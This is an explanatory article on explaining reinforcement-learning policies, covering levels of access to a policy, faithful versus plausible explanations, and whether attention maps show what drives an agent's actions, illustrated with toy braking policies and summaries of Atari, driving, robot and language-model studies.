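# Explaining reinforcement learning policies: attention maps, importance scores and information measures

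## What is a policy, and what does a method need to see to explain it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Researchers have trained policies that play Go and StarCraft, control robots and drive simulated cars.

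In most modern systems the rule is a neural network with far too many parameters for anyone to read, so even the engineers who trained it can't easily say why it braked. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to answer such questions, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. Their approaches include attention maps, feature-importance scores and information-theoretic measures. Which of these a person can use depends on how much of the policy they can access.

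### Observations, actions and rewards

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) presents a small driving simulator that has all the standard parts. The agent drives one car on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead. At each time step it receives an observation, here a table of 25 numbers giving the presence, position and velocity of its own car and of the four nearest vehicles in front. It picks one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The simulator then moves all the cars and returns a reward, with a penalty of 1 for a collision and bonuses of up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right.

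The state is the full situation on the road. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, and in this simulator it leaves out 46 of the other vehicles. When the agent receives the whole state, the two are the same, and much of the literature uses "state" for both.

An agent that cared only about the next reward would drive badly. Training therefore aims at the return, the total of all future rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

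$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the third reward from now is a collision penalty of 1, the penalty lowers the present return by 0.81.

A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses two value functions: $v^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$, and $q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. A real agent has only estimates of these values, and they may be wrong. Some systems compute the estimates in a network separate from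 the policy, while others derive the policy from them by estimating $q$ for every available action and taking the action with the highest estimate.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

A policy's actions affect its next input, which causes problems that don't arise for a classifier. When a classifier labels an X-ray as healthy or diseased, for example, the label has no effect on the next X-ray.

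de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the trouble with a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. The camera image includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is on. Its predictions on recorded driving are excellent, since the indicator and the braking always go together, and on the road it drives badly. An identical network that learns from images with the dashboard masked out drives well. The same paper reproduces results from a realistic driving simulator in which one network received the car's recent path and another did not. The network with the path predicted held-out driving better, yet it drove only a little over half as far and collided nearly twice as often, though the spread on the collision counts is wide.

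*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that accounts like this one confuse causality with covariate shift, the drift between the situations in the training data and those the learner's own actions bring about. The dispute is about what to call the problem and how to fix it. On either account, a policy helps produce its own inputs, and a record of someone else's driving is a poor guide to how the policy will respond to them.

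Rewards can also come well after the actions that lead to them. A driver who moves left now may be preparing to pass a truck ten seconds later, so part of the reason for the action is a reward that is not in the current observation. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that definitions of explanation built for classifiers do not carry over unchanged, because an agent's choices depend on goals and plans as well as input features. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a system may contain several opaque models that work together, such as a policy and a value estimate, so explaining one does not explain the whole system.

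With a classifier, one nearly always wants to explain the label, but with a policy one might want to explain a single action, a pattern of behaviour or a result, and these can have different explanations. Beechey and colleagues imagine a car that follows road signs and turns right at the first junction, where both left and right lead to the destination. The sign explains the turn but not the length of the journey, because the two routes are equally long.

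Another difficulty is that a habit may not be visible in any single action. Rachum and colleagues describe a music recommender that plays the same song in answer to a tenth of all requests. The song is a good choice each time, so a method that explains single choices would not reveal the repetition. In their highway simulator, the agent spent the first four million training steps learning to go slowly and keep right. After that it sped up and crashed more often, because it gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the extra collisions. No single frame of the drive contains that explanation. When they pooled three earlier surveys, they counted 105 papers on explaining actions and 192 on explaining whole policies, but none described a method that lets a user pick out a recurring pattern and ask about it.

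### Two braking policies

Real policies are too complicated for anyone to know the right explanation in advance, but two toy policies are simple enough that we can. Each takes two inputs, whether an obstacle is ahead and whether the traffic light is red, and either brakes or drives on.

Policy A brakes if an obstacle is ahead or the light is red. On its roads, each of these conditions holds half the time, independently of the other.

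Policy B brakes only for an obstacle and ignores the light. But an observer has only logs of its driving, and in those logs obstacles and red lights always appear together. Perhaps the only obstacles on that road are pedestrians, who cross exactly when the cars have a red light.

| Obstacle ahead | Light red | Policy A | Policy B | Does the case occur in policy B's logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | drives on | drives on | yes |
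| no | yes | brakes | drives on | no |
| yes | no | brakes | brakes | no |
| yes | yes | brakes | brakes | yes |

Policy A is awkward because either signal is enough by itself, so removing one when both are present changes nothing. Policy B is awkward because the informative cases are missing from the record. It resembles the dashboard example, from which de Haan and colleagues conclude that recorded data cannot in general separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. To tell them apart, somebody has to set one signal, leave the other alone and watch what happens.

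### Six levels of access

Whether somebody can do that depends on their access. The usual terms for levels of access come from audits of AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as letting evaluators send inputs and see outputs, but not inspect weights, activations or intermediate computations. White-box access lets them inspect the internals, and grey-box access lies in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same scale to define three tiers of access for outside evaluators.

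This is too coarse for policies because it sorts only access to the model, and a policy also has an environment. It also tends to blur the difference between reading records of what a policy did and testing it on new inputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes operating logs as grey-box access, reasonably, because a company running someone else's model will have them. Under that scheme, someone with policy B's logs has more access than someone who can only try inputs on it, but only the person trying inputs can find out about the light. Six levels of access separate these cases.

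| Level | What the explainer can do | With a braking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of behaviour | Read past observations and actions | See when the car braked |
| Queries | Feed in a chosen observation and read off the action or its probability | Present a red light and a clear road |
| Control of the simulator | Set the state of the environment and run the policy onward | Put an obstacle on the road and see whether the car stops in time |
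| Gradients | Compute how an output changes with a tiny change in each input | Measure how the braking probability responds to the light's pixels |
| Internal activations and weights | Read and edit the numbers inside the network | Find a unit that responds to red lights and switch it off |
| Retraining | Train again under altered conditions | Train a new driver that never receives the light |

Having one of these kinds of access doesn't always mean having the others. Anyone who has the weights can also query the policy, but a researcher who downloads a trained network may have no simulator to run it in, and a crash investigator may have years of logs but no working copy of the policy.

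Methods that learn from stored trajectories depend on the quality of those trajectories, and Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these methods struggle to judge states the trajectories do not contain. The survey contrasts them with methods that interact with a live environment. One of these, StateMask, trains a second network to replace the agent's action with a random one at chosen moments while reducing the final reward as little as possible. If a random action does not reduce the reward, the agent's choice at that moment did not matter. This is a sensible test, but it requires a live environment and cannot be run on stored trajectories alone.

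Queries take much less computation. To measure tailgating, Rachum and colleagues propose taking a fixed set of observations in which the car is close behind another and averaging the probability that the policy does not slow down, which requires no simulation. They acknowledge that a policy may do something arbitrary on observations it does not receive in practice. Such inputs are called off-distribution, and someone who invents inputs to explain a policy can easily produce one without noticing.

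Retraining is in one respect the weakest level, although it looks like the most powerful. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes a procedure that removes a feature, trains the model again and measures how much the error grows. The increase shows how useful the feature is to a learner, but not necessarily how the original policy used it, because the new policy solves a different problem. Beechey and colleagues raise this objection to a similar proposal.

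### Two senses of "agnostic"

Papers often sort explanation methods into "model-agnostic" and "model-specific", but they use these labels for two different properties, so the label alone doesn't establish what access a method needs.

The terms "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" can describe either the range of networks on which a method works or whether the method needs access to a network's internals. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses the second meaning. It says that a model-agnostic method requires only input and output, and that methods that rely on gradients are "strictly model-specific". *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, also says that model-agnostic methods by definition cannot access a model's weights. Gajcin and Dusparic define the terms by range, with model-specific methods built for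 a particular type of algorithm, but their table lists gradient-based maps as model-specific. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) also defines the terms by range, but it lists gradient-based methods as model-agnostic, provided the network is differentiable, meaning that small changes in its numbers produce smooth changes in its output.

Working on any architecture and working without access to a network's internals are different properties, so they need separate terms. A plain gradient is architecture-agnostic because it works on any differentiable network, with or without attention or convolutional layers. But computing it means working backwards through the network's internals, so *OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, marks it as needing white-box access. The toolkit marks SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution from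 inputs and outputs, as not needing that access. An attention map requires more than either method, because the network must contain an attention layer and the explainer must be able to read the weights that layer computes.

Any method that needs no access to a network's internals is architecture-agnostic, because it cannot depend on what is inside. But some architecture-agnostic methods, such as the plain gradient, do need that access. A tool described as "agnostic" may therefore not work on a policy that can only be queried.

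### Faithful and plausible explanations

Access determines which explanations a person can produce, but it doesn't make them true. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what determines the policy's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep the two separate. They were writing about language models, but the distinction isn't specific to language.

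The claim that policy B brakes because the light is red is false, even though it is very plausible and agrees with what everybody expects of a car and with every entry in the log. The driver that learned from dashboard images brakes because its own brake indicator is on. That explanation sounds absurd, but it is faithful.

Asking people whether an explanation seems good therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Testing whether people perform better with explanations than without does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights showed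 nothing about how the model reached its answers.

Explanations can only be tested indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions, that their results vary with the task and the model, and that validation is still an open problem. Cheng and colleagues report that the common test in reinforcement learning is to remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and see whether the agent's performance drops.

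Strict faithfulness is probably too much to ask. An explanation simpler than the network discards information, so it will disagree with the network on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness, such as whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or in a given region of the input space. That seems right, but researchers still need a way to establish the degree. Many tests assume that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. A test that used only policy B's logs would give a perfect score to the rule "brake if and only if the light is red", because the rule reproduces every logged action, even though the light played no part in any of them.

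## What do attention maps show, and do they show what drove the action?

Some neural networks contain an attention layer, which computes a weight for each part of its input and passes the parts on in proportion to those weights. An attention map shows these weights drawn over the input. Such maps are appealing as explanations because the network computes the weights while choosing its action, so anyone who can read its internal activations can draw the map without estimating the weights afterwards. But the part with the largest weight did not necessarily drive the action.

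### How an attention layer computes its weights

An attention layer takes a set of inputs, which may be patches of an image, words in a sentence or entries in a table of nearby cars. For each input $i$ the network computes two lists of numbers, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It also computes a query $q$, a list as long as a key. The layer multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$, and the output $o$ is the sum of the values in those proportions:

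$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}, \qquad o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so more weight on one input means less for the others. Many networks first divide the scores by the square root of the number of entries in each key, which stops long keys from producing extreme weights. Training adjusts the parts of the network that produce queries, keys and values, without any labels for where attention should go.

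Suppose a braking policy has two inputs, one for the obstacle and one for the traffic light. If the score is 2.2 for the light and 0 for the obstacle, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. An attention map of this policy would show nine tenths of the attention on the light.

The main difficulty follows from the formula. The keys determine where the weight goes, but the layer passes on the values. A network can therefore learn a key that closely matches the query for an input whose value carries no information.

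### An agent that sees only through attention

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari-playing agent whose policy receives information from the picture only through attention.

1. The agent receives a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the picture, and a ConvLSTM, a convolutional layer with a memory of earlier frames, turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells with 128 numbers in each.
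2. In each cell, 8 of these numbers form the key and 120 form the value. The agent appends to both the same 64 numbers that encode the cell's position. Without them, adding up the cells would destroy all information about where anything was.
3. A second memory network, an LSTM, holds the agent's state from the previous step. A small network computes four queries from that state, without any input from the current frame.
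4. For each query, the softmax over all 540 cells gives one attention map, and the weighted sum of the values gives an "answer" of 184 numbers.
5. The four answers, the four queries, the last action and the last reward go through a small network into the LSTM, from which the agent computes the probabilities of its actions and an estimate of the return.

The frame contains 100,800 numbers, and the four answers together contain 736. Mott and colleagues call this a bottleneck and use it to justify the maps. They argue that because the policy receives information about the current frame only through the answers, the weights that produced the answers should show what information the policy used.

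The bottleneck did not generally lower performance. Over 57 games, the agent's median score was 407% of a human's, against 285% for a comparable network without attention or memory. But the results varied widely by game. In Seaquest, the attention agent reached 547% and the other network 9%, while in Battle Zone the attention agent reached only 2% and the other network 152%.

The bright cells in the maps usually cover the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score. In Ms Pacman and Alien, attention runs along the corridors ahead of the character, and when a ghost is on one path the agent picks another. In Breakout and Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues found what they call tripwires, which are spots of attention some way from the player, often in empty parts of the screen. The agent moves when a ball or a bullet crosses one. They point out that saliency maps made by disturbing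 parts of the picture have trouble with decisions that depend on something being absent from the frame, so attention maps have an advantage there.

Each key has a content part and a position part, so the attention score is the sum of a content term and a position term, and comparing them shows which one led to the attention weight. In the racing game Enduro, one query scans the horizon and then tracks a car by its content. Another attends to the patch of road just in front of the player, regardless of what is there.

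To test whether the agent acts on what it attends to, Mott and colleagues drew an extra fish into the pixels of Seaquest, a submarine game. The fish entered from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the submarine moved towards it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

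The fish clearly caused both the attention and the shots. But the experiment changed the picture, not the attention weights, so it would have given the same result in a network where the fish affected attention and action separately. Only the architecture rules that out here, because the picture can't affect the action except through attention.

A second experiment did change the weights. The researchers set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and let the agent play four games. Its scores did not get worse, so the agent was getting little information through the small weights in the dark parts of the map. This must be true for the map to be trustworthy, but the experiment does not show which of the bright parts mattered. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

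### Attention in transformer policies

Few policies have a single attention step that everything must pass through. Transformers, which underlie large language models and are a standard choice for motion forecasting in cars, take their input as units called tokens. In each layer, every token has its own query and attends to the other tokens. Each layer usually contains several attention computations side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. With 280 tokens, one head in one layer produces 280 × 280 = 78,400 weights, so anyone who wants a single map has to select or average weights.

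A transformer also has paths around attention. Each layer adds its result to the vector that was already there:

$$h^{k} = h^{k-1} + \Delta h^{k}$$

Here $h^k$ is a token's vector after layer $k$, and $\Delta h^k$ is what the layer computed, partly by attention and partly by an ordinary network applied to each token alone. Even if a layer gives a token no attention, the token's vector still passes to the next layer through the first term. Attention also mixes information between tokens from layer to layer. By the fifth layer, the vector in the traffic light's position may contain mostly information about the obstacle, so a weight of 0.9 on that vector doesn't mean a weight of 0.9 on the light.

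Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, studied attention in three driving agents with such an architecture. They asked whether the reward used in training changes where a policy's attention goes. All three agents learned by soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on traffic recordings from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Their rewards were nested:

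- The basic agent lost 1 for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light.
- The minimal agent had the same penalties, plus 0.2 for progress along the route and minus 0.2 for leaving it.
- The complete agent also had terms for comfort and speed limits, and a penalty of up to 0.2 that grew continuously once a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away at current speeds.

The network receives 280 tokens: 200 for points on the road, 40 for the eight nearest road users, 25 for traffic lights, 10 for the planned route and 5 for the car itself. Sixteen learned vectors attend to these tokens, and four further layers process the result. The attention map shows the weights of the first attention step, averaged over heads and over the sixteen vectors, then summed by type of token. It doesn't include the four further layers.

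The agents rewarded for following a route gave it more attention. The basic agent, which earned nothing for following a route, gave the route tokens 7.1% of its attention, compared with 33.5% for the minimal agent and 16.4% for the complete agent. The complete agent gave more attention to other road users than the minimal one did, 5.6% against 4.2%. Within single drives, the complete agent's attention to other road users tended to rise with the risk of collision, with a mean rank correlation of 0.29 in the 31 scenarios where risk varied enough to measure. Pooling all time steps from all drives reduced the correlation to 0.09, because busy and quiet streets differ in both risk and attention for reasons unrelated to what happens within a drive. The same problem could affect any study that correlates attention with events across many episodes.

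During danger in one scenario, the study's complete agent gave each token for another road user five to eight times as much attention as each road token. On average over all fifty scenarios, it gave each road token more attention than each token for another road user. Other road users received 5.6% of the attention spread over 40 tokens, or 0.14% each, while the road received 52.1% over 200 tokens, or 0.26% each. These averages include calm stretches as well as dangerous ones, so they don't contradict the result from the single scenario, but they suggest that it is specific to that scenario rather than typical of the agent.

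The researchers report that the complete agent's attention to other road users was on average 151% higher in calm phases, which they interpret as learned vigilance. Selection affects this result too, because the average covers only the 16 of 26 scenarios in which the difference was positive. In the other 10, the difference was absent or reversed.

The attention analysis used one trained agent of each kind. Reinforcement learning is noisy, and even runs with the same starting seed diverge once their rewards differ, so some of the contrast between the agents may be chance. The team also trained only the complete agent and obtained the other two from the simulator's developers. Still, a 4.7-fold difference in attention to the route, in the direction the rewards would suggest, is hard to explain by noise alone.

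A policy can attend to a danger and still fail to avoid it. In the study's scenario with the five-to-eightfold figure, the correlation between risk and attention to other road users was 0.77 for the complete agent and 0.99 for the basic agent, which crashed after 39 of the 80 time steps. However, a near-perfect correlation is easier to get on a short run in which risk climbs steadily towards a crash.

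Benabdelouahad and colleagues write that attention weights may not reflect the causal chain from input to output, and they limit their claim to how reward affects the distribution of attention. That claim is still useful. If an engineer adds a route bonus and attention to the route doesn't change, the engineer has a reason to look more closely. But the engineer can't conclude from the map that the route tokens produced a particular turn.

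### "Attention" in networks without an attention layer

Some papers on reinforcement learning also use "attention" to mean a feature-importance score. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) tracks attention in this sense in agents learning to play Pong. The agents are ordinary convolutional networks with no attention layer, trained by an actor-critic algorithm. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer, in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the pixels.

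They applied it to 150 frames per agent. In the last hidden layer, they kept the neurons that accounted for 90% of the relevance and traced each one back to the picture. They then averaged the relevance over each object: the balls, the two paddles, the scores and the walls. One metric ranks the objects by relevance, and another records which combinations of objects a single neuron responds to.

Fifty agents were trained on each of three versions of Pong. The first was the normal game, the second added a ball that brought no reward, and in the third both balls brought points. Relevance scores were higher for the rewarded ball in the first two versions and slightly higher for the additional ball in the third. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still gave it some relevance.

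To test whether the scores reflected behaviour, the researchers designed 100 situations in which both balls arrive at the agent's side at once, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. The agents' choices matched the relative scores, and those trained with the worthless ball sometimes still went for it. The driving study lacks this kind of behavioural check. The result is still a correlation across agents, because nobody suppressed a network's response to a ball to see whether the paddle moved differently.

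Beylier and colleagues also computed the metrics throughout training. In the agents that learned successfully, relevance on the agent's own paddle appeared late, at about the time the score rose. A performance curve alone would show that something had improved, but not what. The method doesn't need an attention layer, so it can be applied to policies that have no attention map, but any doubts about its results concern importance scores, not attention weights.

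### A large weight can do nothing

Policy B brakes for obstacles and ignores the light. An attention layer can implement it while giving nearly all its weight to the light. Let the weights be 0.9 for the light and 0.1 for the obstacle in every situation. The light's value is 0 whether it is red or green, and the obstacle's value is 10 if there is an obstacle and 0 if there isn't. The car brakes if the output is above 0.5. With an obstacle ahead and a red light, the output is

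$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1$$

and the car brakes. The input with nine tenths of the attention contributes nothing to the sum, and the one with a tenth supplies all of it.

One might hope to expose this by deleting an input and watching the output. The result depends on how one deletes it.

| Change, with an obstacle ahead and a red light | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Delete the light, leave the other weight at 0.1 | 1 |
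| Delete the light, rescale the other weight to 1 | 10 |
| Delete the obstacle, with or without rescaling | 0 |
| Turn the light green but leave it in the input | 1 |

Without rescaling, deleting the obstacle changes the output and deleting the light does not. With rescaling, deleting the light changes the output by 9 and deleting the obstacle changes it by 1, so a researcher who ranks inputs by the size of the change would conclude that the light is nine times as important. Rescaling also produces an output of 10, which never occurs when this policy drives, so whatever comes after the attention layer receives an off-distribution input. If the policy only compares the output with 0.5, the car brakes as before. If it used the output to set the brake pressure, the car would brake ten times as hard.

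Both deletions are legitimate. Deleting the light without rescaling measures what it added to this sum, while deleting it with rescaling measures what the layer would have computed if the light had not competed for weight. That competition matters here because the light took nine tenths of the weight away from the obstacle. Neither deletion shows whether the car would have braked if the light had been green, which is what a passenger wants to know. The last row of the table does show this, and it requires only a query to the policy.

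Mott and colleagues used rescaling when they removed the faint weights. In the braking example, their cut-off would be a tenth of 0.9, or 0.09. The obstacle's weight of 0.1 is just above that, so it would be kept. The output would stay at 1 and the map would pass the test, even though its brightest spot is on an input that has no effect on the output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

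The argument over whether this happens in practice began with language models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied networks that classify text. According to the driving study, it found that attention weights often did not correlate with importance computed from gradients. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, add that changing the attention weights often had very little effect on the prediction. If quite different weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to see how one set of weights could be the reason for it.

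Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and that it can be informative if researchers validate it properly. An attention map might be a true explanation without being the only one.

Each side is partly right about Policy A, which brakes for an obstacle or a red light. The weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, and each input has a value of 10 when its signal is present and 0 otherwise. When both signals are present, the output is 10 whatever the weights are, because attention weights sum to 1. The weights therefore can't account for this action, and Jain and Wallace's doubt looks well founded. Yet someone who concluded from the map that the car braked because of the red light would be right, in the sense that the red light alone would have been enough. Their only mistake would be to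 think that the obstacle didn't matter. So even when changing the weights doesn't change the output, the highlighted input may still have been relevant.

The two sides disagree about whether the map must identify the one cause of an action or only show which inputs deserve a closer look. Even policy A's map falls short of the first standard, but it meets the second, provided that those inputs are then tested. Policy B's map is worse by both standards, because the input it highlights would lead an investigator to the wrong signal until someone tested it.

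### What happens when researchers intervene

Correlations between attention and other scores can't establish whether attention shows what drove an action, because the other scores may be wrong. Several studies from 2026 changed something inside a model or in its input, and recorded attention and behaviour separately.

*STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a control policy. It uses robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The researchers noticed that the layers near the output became less sensitive to the object the robot was supposed to handle. To counter this, they edited the updates $\Delta h^k$ in the last third of the layers without changing the trained weights. Each of these layers adds a running average of its own update and those before it, so that information about the object fades more slowly.

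The edit changed what the robots did. The success rate of a policy called GR00T-N1.5, averaged over six simulated tasks, rose from 41.0% to 46.3%. On a different set of tasks, the average for another policy, π0.5, rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. This second average includes a rise from 6.8% to 18.8% on tasks with altered goals and small losses on three of the other four groups.

The researchers then painted over the object in the image and measured how much the policy's internal vector changed in a late layer, in both the original and edited versions of π0.5. The relative change was 0.056 in the original policy and 0.087 in the edited one, and painting over background or scattered pixels had less effect in both. The late layers depended more on the object after the edit. But the attention maps of three late layers looked much the same as before, and the share of attention on the object stayed close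 to the original across the layers, so comparing only the maps would not have revealed the change.

The edit acts on the path around attention and by design doesn't directly change the maps, although later maps could have shifted because their inputs changed. The result proves that a policy's dependence on an object can change with hardly a trace in its attention maps, but not that the unedited policy's maps were misleading. Zhao and colleagues also tested a rival method that uses attention to find and remove distracting parts of the image. It raised the average success rate of a third policy, OpenVLA, from 30.3% to 34.3%, but left GR00T-N1.5's unchanged on one set of tasks and slightly lowered it on the other. Attention therefore contains usable information about what matters in some policies, but not reliably.

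Some researchers believe that function words and punctuation help language models carry context forward. Dangal and Shakya tested whether attention to these tokens matters by increasing it directly. They added a bonus to the score of every such token before the softmax, in all layers and heads, and confirmed that attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens. If this attention helped the models carry context forward, their performance should have improved. GPT-2 and a small Llama model showed no significant improvement. A larger Llama model got worse, though in only two runs, and in OPT-1.3B gains at short distances and losses at long ones roughly cancelled out.

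Inserting real commas at clause boundaries did help, at least compared with inserting random words. The researchers conclude that such tokens matter because of what the network computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive. In the formula's terms, the values mattered more than the weights. The evidence has a gap because they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the missing effects are at distances of 40 to 90.

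Their other argument is weaker. They claim that how fast attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, and they cite a comparison in which OPT-1.3B found the right fact in 84.0% of trials and the small Llama model in 58.5%. But by their own measurements, attention fades faster in the Llama model, so its worse retrieval is what one would expect if attention mattered.

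In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) varied the input rather than changing attention directly. They gave a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, a set of tasks with a tool that never worked. After the tool had failed several times, they inserted a message and measured how much attention the message received and whether the model gave up.

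| Message | Mean attention to the message | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Technical notice, impersonal | 0.25 | 8% |
| Technical notice, first person | 0.30 | 12% |
| Reassurance and permission to stop, first person | 0.43 | 36% |
| Reassurance and permission to stop, impersonal | 0.47 | 14% |
| The first-person reassurance with its words shuffled | 0.55 | 8% |

Without any message, the model abandoned 8% of the tasks. The shuffled message therefore had no visible effect, although it drew the most attention. The same words in the right order more than quadrupled the share of tasks abandoned, while drawing less attention. Santana and Vico think attention followed how surprising the wording was. They measured it in only one of the model's 32 layers, 24 of which use a different mechanism that produces no such map, so attention in another layer might have followed behaviour more closely.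 Even so, the comparison of the two messages with identical words is a strong warning against ranking inputs by their attention.

In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted a paragraph about a risk into company filings and measured how much this changed a language model's recommendation to sell. They then identified the few attention heads that focused most selectively on the paragraph and blocked them from attending to it, but the recommendation didn't change. Blocking every head removed 44% to 48% of the paragraph's effect.

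The same problem we saw with policy A occurs here inside a network. When several heads can each supply the information, removing some of them changes nothing. A researcher who stopped after the first experiment would have wrongly concluded that attention to the paragraph had no effect, although the network could work without the most visible heads.

These studies differ in how far they bear on reinforcement learning.

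| Study | Model | Trained by reinforcement learning? | Did the researchers alter attention weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mott and colleagues | Atari agents with an attention bottleneck | Yes | Yes, they removed the faint ones |
| Benabdelouahad and colleagues | Driving agents | Yes | No |
| Beylier and colleagues | Pong agents | Yes | The agents have none |
| Zhao and colleagues | Robot policies adapted from vision-language models | None described | No, they edited a path around attention |
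| Dangal and Shakya | Small language models without further training | No | Yes, they raised selected ones |
| Santana and Vico | Qwen3.5-4B | Not reported | No, they varied the message |
| Liu and Liu | Language models that read long documents | Not reported | Yes, they blocked selected heads and then all heads |

In this group, only Mott and colleagues altered the attention weights of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and they left the large weights in place. The evidence that a large weight can have no effect on the output comes from arithmetic and from language models. Policies trained by reinforcement learning use the same attention layer, so this probably happens in them too, but how often is an open question.

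### Does a strict bottleneck escape the objection?

A defender of the Atari agent could reply that most of this evidence concerns networks with many layers and paths that bypass attention. The Atari agent has one attention step, and information from the image can reach the policy only through it. If a cell has almost no weight in any of the four maps, the policy receives almost nothing from that cell at that step.

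The reply is partly right. In a transformer, a token that is dark in one map may still affect the action through another head, another layer or its own vector. In the Atari agent, a dark cell can affect the action only if its value is large enough to offset its tiny weight, and the cut-off experiment suggests that the agents didn't depend on this for their scores. Dark regions are much better evidence in a bottleneck than elsewhere. The reply doesn't make bright regions better evidence, because a single attention step can put 0.9 of its weight on a value of zero, as in the braking example.

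Each cell also depends on more than the pixels directly under it. By the filter sizes in the paper, a cell depends on a square of 36 by 36 pixels in the current frame, while neighbouring cells are only 8 pixels apart, so a single pixel affects about twenty cells. Information about an enemy under a dark cell can therefore reach the policy through a bright cell beside it, and the map will show the attention in slightly the wrong place. On a screen 160 pixels wide, this error is small enough for asking which side of the screen mattered, but too large for telling apart two objects that nearly touch.

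Memory is a more serious problem, and the agent has it both before and after the attention step. Before attention, the ConvLSTM mixes each frame with information it kept from earlier ones. If its memory uses the same 3 by 3 filters as its input, information can travel one cell per time step, so after 19 steps information from the left edge of the screen can reach a cell at the right edge. The bright cell may therefore contain information about an object that was somewhere else or has since disappeared.

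The LSTM comes after the attention step and retains answers from earlier steps. A driving policy of this type might attend to a light as it turns red, store that fact, and then attend to the road surface at the next step while it brakes. The map from the moment of braking would show the road. All the visual information did pass through the bottleneck, as defenders of attention maps say, but some of it passed through earlier. Explaining the action would require the maps from all previous steps and a way to tell what the LSTM had kept from them.

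Mott and colleagues' results suggest that the agent depends heavily on memory. They trained two further versions whose attention didn't depend on the LSTM's state. Over seven games, the median score fell from 541% of a human's to about 275%, and performance dropped in every game except Seaquest, where these versions did better. The researchers explain that Seaquest requires little sequential decision-making because its enemies follow a fixed pattern. They also injected the fish in Seaquest, so their best demonstration that the agent acts on what it currently attends to comes from the game in which, by their account, history matters least.

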